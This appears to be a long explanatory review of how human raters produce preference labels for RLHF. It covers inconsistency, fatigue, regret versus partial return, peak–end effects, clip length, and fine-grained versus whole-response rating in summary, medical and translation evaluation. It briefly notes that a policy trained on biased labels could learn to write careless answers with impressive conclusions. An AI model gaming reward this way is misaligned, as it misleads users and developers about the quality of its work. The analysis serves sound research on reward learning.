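Many labelers started without clear criteria. One man treated knocking over a can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot grasp a fallen can, so his early and late labels in the same dataset reflected different standards. Others didn't know what was normal for the robot. For example, they couldn't tell whether the arm had taken a long path until they had seen how long its paths usually were.

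Participants also missed details. One didn't notice a can bump against the table, and nobody could see how hard the gripper was squeezing. Staying focused was also hard, even though sessions averaged only about 15 minutes. One participant called the work "incredibly tedious". The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how many labels they changed.

Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool to address them. It begins with pairs that differ clearly, so that raters see the range of possible behaviour early. It marks moments such as collisions, indicates how unusual a feature of the run is, and shows raters whether they gave the same answer when a pair came up again. In a test with 42 new participants, half used this tool and half used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw ten of them twice.

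| | Plain interface | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| "I can easily establish comparison criteria" (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| "I may overlook some important details" (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

Raters who used the tool were more consistent and found it easier to form criteria, but they took 39% longer. They were just as likely to feel they had overlooked something, and their confidence didn't rise significantly.

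The gain in consistency may have several causes. The tool combined several kinds of help. It also chose which pairs people saw, so some of its repeated pairs may have been easier. Its messages about consistency could have encouraged people to remember their earlier answers. The experiment shows that some inconsistency comes from the rating interface and can be reduced, but not that the labels became more accurate, because it had no measure of which video was better. Judging a longer run would also depend on how people remember a sequence of events.

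### Ratings without a settled preference

The difficulties above concern raters who have a preference to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no stable preference. They draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that slight changes in wording or order can alter their answers.

In two datasets of human ratings, the same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical items. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 683 cases in which someone rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or 20%. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing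 but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these swings don't cancel out in a large dataset, as random ones mostly would. Their evidence is that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts.

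The figures support a narrower conclusion than they first appear to. The paper's summary presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they are the difference between two halves of the raters. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half as much. Even removing raters at random would flip some close votes. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. The 18.6% concerns ratings of prompts, whereas most RLHF data compares responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

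Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though it would be a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among raters who had passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and content of the prompts. Still, people can pass a few checks and stop paying attention later. Unstable answers can also contain useful information. Someone who chooses A on three occasions out of four may have a weak preference for A, and training can use that.

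*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a more direct test of how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the responses before asking about the choice. Some participants didn't report the swap and justified the response they had rejected. Others didn't report it either, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they apparently still remembered some of it. Asking raters to explain their verdicts may therefore be an unreliable quality check, because people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made. Failing to notice a swap could again be a lapse of attention, so it doesn't prove that the person had no preference.

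A rater's condition at the time may matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress could shift preferences in a consistent direction, for instance towards responses with strong emotional validation. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the scores depend on the rater's state s:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

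Suppose raters prefer the more accurate of two responses 70% of the time when rested but only 40% of the time when exhausted. If exhausted raters supply a third of the labels, the more accurate response wins 60% of comparisons. If they supply 80%, it wins only 46%, and the reward model learns to favour the less accurate one. Collecting more labels or checking agreement between raters might not reveal the problem, because the preferences of people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

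Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this shift as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not measured it. Most public evidence of strain among raters is about people who moderate harmful content, and much less is about people who compare chatbot responses. Lyu's interviewees reported boredom and fatigue, but nobody measured whether this pushed their choices in a particular direction. Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen before, so some of the predictions can be tested only with data that developers hold.

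## What a rater adds up when judging a whole run of behaviour

Even a rested rater with firm preferences has to combine many moments into one rating. Kaufmann and colleagues report that most RLHF research assumes the rater values each moment separately and adds up the values with equal weight. This assumption is convenient because reinforcement learning also maximises a sum of rewards, but experiments with simulated vehicles, cold water and unpleasant noises suggest that people judge differently.

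### Partial return and regret

The sum of the rewards within a clip is its *partial return*. It is partial because it leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. The standard model puts the partial returns of two clips, Σr₁ and Σr₂, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. They measure this by a clip's *regret*, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. (This is not the regret of a learning algorithm over many runs.) If every action has a certain outcome, the formulas are

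regret = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(regret₂ − regret₁)

where V*(s) is the largest total reward that an agent could still earn from situation s. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and any mistake raises it.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, loses another point for crossing a roadblock, and gains 50 points when it reaches its destination. Two clips each show three moves, starting ten moves from the destination. In one, the van drives towards the destination and crosses an unavoidable roadblock. In the other, it drives away from the destination along a clear road.

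| | Best total from start | Reward in clip | Best total from end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination, over a roadblock | 39 | −4 | 43 | 0 |
| Away from the destination, clear road | 40 | −3 | 37 | 6 |

A rater who judges by partial return has a 73% chance of preferring the van that drives the wrong way, because its penalties total 1 less, while a rater who judges by regret has a 99.8% chance of preferring the van that drives towards its destination. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car speeds towards a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip stops before the impact, only the scrape is penalised, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

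When outcomes are uncertain, regret compares the expected result of the chosen action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high return but is usually a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on how researchers train them and present the task.

The two models make identical predictions if both runs start in the same situation, finish the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The choice of model therefore matters more for short clips, single reasoning steps and turns in a longer conversation, where a rater may also consider what comes next.

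Another weakness of partial return is that two rewards can predict the same preferences but lead to different behaviour. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But each move now earns 1 instead of losing 1, so the van does best by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow regret, a learner recovers a reward with the same best policies as the true one, a guarantee that partial return lacks.

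### The delivery game

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game like the one above. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding participants who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

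Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.573, against 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50% for the answers participants actually gave. Regret's advantage is small, and neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could also answer "same".

A more flexible model, with weights fitted to the data, reached a loss of 0.548. When the weights are scaled so that the rewards within the clip have a weight of 1, the value of the end position has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position has a weight of −0.53. Under the regret model, those two weights would be 1 and −1, and under the partial return model, both would be 0. People apparently cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the rewards it collected on the way, but only partly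 allowed for how good its starting position had been.

The researchers also trained policies on the comparisons. With the first 1,437, partial return produced a policy that drove the van worse than random driving, while regret produced a nearly perfect one. That failure came more from the constant than from how people judge. The researchers then added pairs in which one clip reached the end of the task sooner, which helped the partial-return method learn that moves cost money. With all the data, both methods did nearly perfectly, though regret succeeded more often with small datasets.

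In this game, a computer can calculate the best total from every square. Nobody can do that for most real tasks, and a rater who doesn't know the best move can't measure how far a decision fell short of it. Still, the weight people gave to the end position is some evidence that the raters of the pen-handling robot contradicted its programmed reward because they cared mainly about how each clip ended.

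### What raters believe the agent can do

Regret is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. But raters may expect mistakes, in which case a fast drive along a cliff looks worse than a slow drive inland. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater imagines the agent will follow.

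One experiment tested whether a video could change what people imagine. One group watched a self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

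People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the one who saw the safe drive. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment shows a difference between two opposite videos but not an effect of either one alone. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

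The crash may have changed what people believed about this car, or it may just have made them think about safety. Dandekar and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who saw the crash also wrote more critical comments about the car's skills. But those comments answered a question about what the car should learn, and anyone who had just watched a crash would probably mention safety.

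The researchers also tested in a simulation whether accurate beliefs produce better labels, and found that they did in most cases but not all. A program labelled runs on a grid with cliffs, assuming that the agent would make random moves at a certain rate. When the agent moved at random half of the time, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect play. When the rate was 10%, assuming perfect play worked better, with a return of 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the correct assumption. The researchers recommend showing raters typical, unselected examples of the current policy's behaviour before they judge.

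### Peaks, ends and duration

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment on how people sum up an extended experience. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, and then for 30 more while it warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Of the 21 who had felt a clear improvement at the end, 17 chose the longer trial.

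The *peak–end rule* explains this. People judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and they give little weight to how long it lasted, which is called *duration neglect*. Both effects also appeared when people judged somebody else's experience. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, participants read discomfort scores that a person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The totals are 15 and 19, so a rater who added up the moments would have judged the second series to be worse. The average of peak and end is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second, which matches the participants' judgement. Across all the series in that study, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration added only 3%.

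Doctors and nurses also judged patients' discomfort during colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes. Their judgments, too, depended mostly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's length. An AI rater is more like these doctors and nurses than like the participants in the cold-water study, because the rater also watches a process rather than feeling it.

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, object that preferring the longer series doesn't prove that people ignore duration. Someone could add up every moment and then add the final change. That gives 15 + 3 = 18 for the series 2, 5, 8 and 19 − 4 = 15 for the longer one, so the longer series still seems less bad. They also suggest that ignoring duration can be a sensible way to read the question. If a friend asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, you describe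 how good it was on average, without rating it higher because you stayed two weeks.

To test when duration matters, researchers played people 27 annoying sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and varied in loudness. Four groups responded in different ways. The table shows how strongly each feature of a sound influenced people's evaluation of it, on a standardised scale so the features can be compared.

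| What people did | Duration | Peak loudness | Final loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated each sound on its own | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Named a payment for hearing it again | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Rated it against a standard sound | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Chose between it and a standard sound | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Duration had much less influence on separate ratings than on comparisons or decisions. The influence of the ending persisted in every group, and people still preferred sounds that grew quieter towards the end. For RLHF, this suggests that pairwise comparisons would reduce duration neglect but leave most of the emphasis on peaks and endings.

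### Dividing an experience into parts

Breaks can change an overall evaluation even if the content stays the same. In *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000), 54 students rated how annoying sounds were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each sound played either continuously or in five parts separated by silences. All the sounds contained the same total amount of noise, but some got louder towards the end and others quieter.

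| | Getting louder at the end | Getting quieter at the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Five parts | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |

The breaks cut the influence of the ending by about half. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that people rate each part, forget how it changed, and then average the ratings. Suppose someone scores a play by averaging their mean enjoyment and their enjoyment at the end. A play that improves in one-point steps from 4 to 9 scores 7.75, and the same play in reverse scores 5.25, a gap of 2.5. If intervals divide the play into three equal acts, and the person scores each act the same way and averages the results, the scores are 6.75 and 6.25, a gap of only 0.5.

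Asking people for continuous ratings while they listened also weakened the ending's influence. In later experiments, reported in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, Ariely and Zauberman (2003) found that dividing an experience into more parts led people to weigh the parts more equally. Marking sections in a long response or pausing a robot video might therefore bring an overall rating closer to the equally weighted sum that reward learning assumes, even if the rater still gives only one rating.

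### From discomfort to text and robots

These experiments are good evidence against an equally weighted sum as a general description of human judgement. They are much weaker evidence about how a rater weights the parts of a chatbot's answer. Memory matters less for text, because a rater can reread the first paragraph of an answer, whereas a sound is gone once it has played. Raters are also unlikely to overlook length in text, given that Hosking's crowdworkers tended to prefer longer responses.

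Videos of robots are closer to the psychologists' material because they unfold over time. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that raters who watch a run may give more weight to its later and more intense parts. Its experiments showed the two videos side by side so that neither run came first, but a rater could still give more weight to the end of both. The peak can also be hard to identify. *PREFAB* (2026), which concerns people labelling their own emotions, points out that a continuous episode with several overlapping events has no obvious peak or end.

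Putting more weight on the ending is sometimes reasonable. The last second of a robot clip shows where the robot is heading, and the last line of a calculation contains the answer. Knox's clips were too short for memory to matter much, yet the end position strongly influenced the participants' choices. But if a rater deducts more for the false sentence in answer A when it comes last than when it comes fourth, although it misleads the user just as much in either place, that weighting is a bias.

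*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that the mathematics is the same whether people truly value a good ending or are biased towards it. A reward model can fit either kind of rater if the reward it gives each moment can depend on earlier ones. The difference still matters to developers, who would want the policy to learn a real preference but not a bias. A policy that learned the bias could write careless answers with impressive conclusions.

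Another approach changes how a reward model divides credit for a judgement among steps. Many different step rewards can fit the same preferences, and ordinary training picks one arbitrarily. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) instead gives more credit to the moments the rater probably paid attention to.

### How long a clip should be

If raters care about what happens after a clip, they have to guess more when the clip is short. Longer clips show more of the consequences, but a rater can judge fewer of them in the same time, and the clips' total rewards vary more. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) express this trade-off as a formula in *SP3O*. They assume that a rater adds up the rewards in a clip, plus a guess at what the current policy would earn afterwards. Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip that begins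 near the goal scores well even if the moves are poor. Participants in the delivery game allowed for about half of the starting value, which put their judgments between this score and regret.

Suppose raters watch N steps in total, in pairs of clips that are each L steps long. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

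ν is the largest possible error in the rater's guess, and γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer samples. The second shrinks with L because the guess is about a more distant future, which is discounted more heavily.

In an example with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, ν = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy's value can exceed 20.

| Clip length (L) | Error from the guess | Total bound, N = 10,000 | Total bound, N = 100,000 |
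|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 4.37 | 3.54 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 3.12 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.87 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 5.43 | 1.72 |

The best length is about 45 steps with the smaller budget and about 70 with the larger one. When Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with clips of 5 to 40 steps, the best length also increased as they raised the budget from one-sixteenth to twice its usual size. However, a program supplied all the preferences, and it took the "guess" from the rewards that actually followed each clip. The experiment therefore tests the trade-off between samples and foresight, but not how well people can foresee what follows a clip.

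Knox and colleagues also varied clip length, from 1 to 20 steps, in 30 simulated delivery games with program-generated labels. When the labels were based on partial return, longer clips clearly helped. When they were based on regret, length made little difference, probably because regret already includes the value of what comes next. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed, so a dataset of 20-step clips contained 20 times as many steps as one of single-step clips and would have taken a human rater far longer to watch.

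The formula in *SP3O* corrects for this by fixing the number of steps watched, but it assumes that every step takes the same time to judge. Christiano's raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, which favours longer clips than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that raters add up the rewards in a long clip as accurately as in a short one. If they mostly remember the peak and the end, that favours shorter clips.

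Better guesses would reduce the need for long clips. With ν = 1 instead of 5 and the smaller budget, the lowest bound in the example falls from about 3.1 to 1.4, nearly as much as it would if raters watched ten times as many steps. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current policy usually behaves, which may be an easy way to improve their guesses.

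## Whether smaller units are judged more reliably

Raters find it hard to combine the parts of a long response into one accurate score, so an obvious remedy is to have them rate each part and combine the ratings with a formula. The most direct tests come from researchers who evaluate summaries, medical answers and translations and want scores that don't depend on the rater. They found that raters who judged parts agreed much more on some qualities and less on others, though some of the gains come from how the researchers measured agreement.

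### Clauses against whole summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people judge whether a long summary is faithful, meaning that the source document supports everything in it. It first surveyed earlier work and found 44 papers in which people had evaluated summaries of this length. Of these, 37 used one judgement of each whole summary, and only six used judgements of smaller parts.

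Krishna and colleagues then tried both approaches on the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories or biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries and models wrote the rest, with an average length of just over 200 words. For the whole-summary scores, three raters gave each summary a single mark, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the papers. For the finer scores, three raters marked whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the percentage of supported clauses. This is a form of atomic fact checking, in which people break a text into very small statements and check each one separately. The team chose clauses because many of the sentences contained several claims.

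The table shows the spread between raters, measured as the standard deviation of their scores for the same summary on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The clause scores varied much less, and both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. However, the two kinds of score came from different people and used different scales. Raters who are one step apart on a five-point scale differ by at least 20 points out of 100, while a disagreement about one clause in twenty changes the score by only 5 points.

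Raters also agreed well on individual clauses. All three gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the biomedical ones. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.74 for the story summaries and 0.53 for the biomedical ones.

Krishna and colleagues also measured accuracy, which few projects do. They planted errors in human-written summaries by swapping names or negating statements, then had raters judge 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses. The raters were right 93% of the time. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source didn't help, and most raters said they needed to read the entire document. These raters were freelancers who had done well on a similar screening test. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored only 62% on such a test, where guessing would give 50%, so small units don't make up for unskilled or careless rating.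 Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, and nobody checked whether whole-summary raters would have noticed them.

### How averaging narrows the spread

A score that averages many small judgements will vary less between raters even if nobody judges any better. Suppose each rater makes n yes/no judgements, and each judgement has an independent chance p of deviating from the usual verdict. The spread of the average is roughly

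√( p(1 − p) / n )

With twenty judgements and a 10% chance of deviating on each, the standard deviation is √(0.09/20), or 6.7 points out of 100. The story summaries probably had about twenty clauses each, since Krishna and colleagues count two or three clauses in a 24-word summary. Their figure of 6.8 is therefore about what we would expect if each rater departed from the usual verdict at random on one clause in ten.

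The formula also predicts that halving the number of judgements will increase the spread by a factor of √2, or about 41%. When Krishna and colleagues kept only half of each rater's clause judgements, the spread rose by 30% to 40%. Averaging therefore seems to explain much of the low spread.

The lower random variation in clause scores is still useful, but developers can also reduce variation by averaging whole-summary ratings from several people. If raters err independently, averaging about seven whole-summary ratings would match the clause scores' consistency for the stories, and two or three would match it for the ordinary biomedical summaries. Rating clause by clause is also slow, with raters in the planted-error test taking a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for twenty. Without comparable times for whole-summary ratings, it is unclear which method gives more reliable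 scores per hour of work.

As with the AI-written justifications for fact-checks, a low spread can also be misleading if the outputs themselves barely differ in score. Reliability compares the rater error with the real differences between outputs:

reliability = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of rater error)

Suppose whole-summary scores have a standard deviation of 14 points between raters, while the true differences between summaries have a standard deviation of 20. Reliability is 400/(400 + 196), or 0.67. If clause scores have a standard deviation of 7.8 between raters but only 6 between summaries, reliability is 36/(36 + 61), or 0.37. Raters agree more closely on the clause scores, but those scores are worse at separating good summaries from bad ones.

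One of Krishna's results suggests this did not happen in their data. They calculated how strongly the human scores correlated with automatic measures of quality, then repeated this many times with different random selections of raters. Compressing a scale doesn't change a correlation, so a narrower scale alone could not make these results more stable. On the biomedical summaries, the 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 0.15 for clause scores and 0.35 for whole-summary scores. The clause scores apparently contained less noise relative to the real differences, although the change of raters and scale may have contributed.

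### Sentences against whole medical answers

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had the same physicians judge the same answers both as a whole and by sentence. The 300 answers covered 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, with one answer per question from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group judged the answers to 50 questions. In one format, they rated the whole answer on correctness, relevance and how well it communicated risks. In the other, they saw the whole answer but rated up to six randomly chosen sentences on the same three criteria.

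The researchers measured agreement on individual sentence ratings and on yes/no verdicts for the whole answer, which they derived from those ratings. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
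| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Smaller units appear to help with correctness and hurt with relevance. For risks, the benefit depends on how the researchers combined the ratings.

The result for correctness is weaker than it looks, because Randolph's kappa does not adjust for how rare a label is. With two possible labels, it always sets chance agreement at 50%. The physicians found very few incorrect sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness scores in the sentence format were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If each rater had marked 3% of items as incorrect at random, two raters would have agreed on 94% of items. Randolph's kappa would then be 0.88 with two labels and 0.91 with three, almost exactly the reported figures. The high agreement may therefore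 show only that the physicians rated nearly everything correct, not that they found the same errors.

Agreement on relevance may have fallen partly because sentences received lower relevance scores than whole answers did, which left more room for raters to disagree. The physicians also described difficulty with the sentence format, which one called "kind of tricky" because they still had to read the highlighted text in context.

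Sentence ratings also took more work:

| | Whole answer | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Confidence in the ratings (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Ease of following the instructions (1–5) | 3.05 | 2.56 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Effort (1–7) | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 2.50 | 1.50 |

The physicians spent nearly twice as long on the sentence ratings and were no more confident in them. They found the work harder but less frustrating. The last three rows come from a survey of only six people.

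A small repeat test was less favourable to sentence ratings. Each physician judged six answers a second time and gave the same correctness rating 97% of the time for whole answers, but 86% of the time for sentences. For relevance, the figures were 86% and 64%. For risks, physicians were more consistent on sentences, at 67% compared with 47% for whole answers. Six answers are too few to settle the matter, but high agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that each rater is consistent.

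### Judging only some of the parts

Developers could reduce the work by having people judge a random sample of the parts. Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on half of each rater's clauses ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with ratings of six. Judging three sentences takes about as long as rating the whole answer.

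These correlations arise partly because the full set includes the sample. Even if the quality of each sentence were unrelated to that of the others, the average of three sentences would have a correlation of √(3/6), or 0.71, with the average of all six. In Krishna's case, each of the three raters also received a different random half, so together they covered about seven-eighths of the clauses. The result therefore shows that judging half the clauses can be enough when several raters each judge a different half, but a single rater would leave the other half unchecked.

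Sampling works better for estimating how faithful a system usually is than for finding a rare fault. Answer A has one false sentence out of ten. A rater who checks five random sentences will miss it half the time, and one who checks three will miss it 70% of the time. But because the misses are random, a policy can't learn to exploit them as easily as errors that raters consistently overlook.

### Marking errors in translations

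Machine translation researchers have compared overall scores with finer judgements for years. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems by human judgement and has changed its method several times. In *direct assessment*, a rater gives a translated passage an overall score from 0 to 100. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a rater marks each faulty stretch of text and records the type of error, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. A formula converts these marks into a score.

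*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) argued that any overall score already depends on the errors a rater has noticed, so it is better to have raters list them. The study compared ten sets of English-to-German and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, including some by human translators. Crowd workers gave overall scores, one group of professional translators gave overall scores from 0 to 6, and another group of professionals listed errors using MQM.

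Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. The professionals' overall scores and MQM also put the systems in similar orders, so replacing crowd workers with professionals changed the system rankings more than replacing overall scores with error marks did. On single passages, though, overall scores and MQM had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5. This low correlation matters for RLHF, which learns from single responses, but it doesn't show which method was more accurate.

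Supporters of MQM also point to better agreement between raters. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites Freitag's figures for MQM, 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, as significantly better than agreement on overall scores. Such comparisons are difficult because the scores have different distributions. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one set of translations, MQM raters found no errors in 31% of passages, which therefore tied for the best score, while only 5% got the top score in direct assessment. Earlier researchers had sorted the scores into bins before comparing them, and the results depend on where they drew the boundaries.

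Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three professional translators judged each passage under three methods. The researchers converted every result into a win, a loss or a tie between two translations and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
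|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| See two translations and choose the better | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| See two translations and mark errors in both | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Marking errors in one translation at a time gave no better agreement than choosing the better of two translations, and choosing cost about a third less. Marking errors with both translations in view gave the best agreement, but the advantage was large only for English–German. Agreement was low for every method, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

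Seeing both translations together also made raters more consistent. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. In RLHF, a rater who judges sentences one response at a time could likewise penalise an error in one response and miss it in the other.

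Kocmi and colleagues combined finer and overall judgements in a method called error span annotation. Raters mark minor and major errors without naming the type, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Their median time per passage averaged 34 seconds, compared with 49 for MQM. The overall scores also matched a separate, more careful MQM evaluation better than scores calculated from the same raters' marks. In two runs, the correlations on single passages were 0.23 and 0.25 for the overall scores, and 0.17 and 0.24 for the calculated ones. Marking errors may be useful mainly as preparation for an overall judgement, because the rater can still allow for a fault that the marks overstate or omit.

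In the newest version, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), raters mark and score several translations on one screen. With three translations instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. The time saving is much clearer than the improvement in agreement, because the gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, from 22.4 to 18.7 points. Raters' disagreement therefore hardly changed relative to the differences they were trying to measure. Rankings of the systems based on part of the data were also only slightly more stable.

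### Where a fault begins and ends

To mark an error, a rater must decide that something is wrong and exactly which words are wrong. Raters agree much less about the exact words.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) used an F1 score to measure how closely two raters' marks match. The score is 1 if they mark exactly the same characters and 0 if their marks don't overlap. Suppose the false sentence in answer A is 80 characters long and the error is a wrong year. If one rater marks the four digits and another marks the whole sentence, F1 is only 2 × 4 / (4 + 80), or about 0.10, although both found the same error. Professional translators working independently scored 0.31 to 0.35. When two raters' marks were used to decide which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, the results agreed 53% to 58% of the time.

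Even the same person marks different words on another day. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM raters repeat their work after two months, the raters again found some error in 62% of the passages where they had found one before, but only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped between the two rounds. They were much more consistent about which passages contained major errors, at 82%.

For training, it may therefore be better to ask raters whether each sentence is faulty than to have them mark the exact words. The two raters who disagreed about the boundaries in answer A would then give the same label. This label is less precise, but a method that penalizes particular tokens could learn where raters like to draw boundaries if it were trained on word-level marks.

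Raters also overlook errors, and they catch some of them on a second look. When Riley's translators reviewed their own marks, they removed about 10% of them and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. They made more changes when reviewing someone else's marks, again adding more than they removed. Two separate groups of raters agreed more with each other after each had reviewed earlier marks, which Riley and colleagues take as evidence that the marks had improved.

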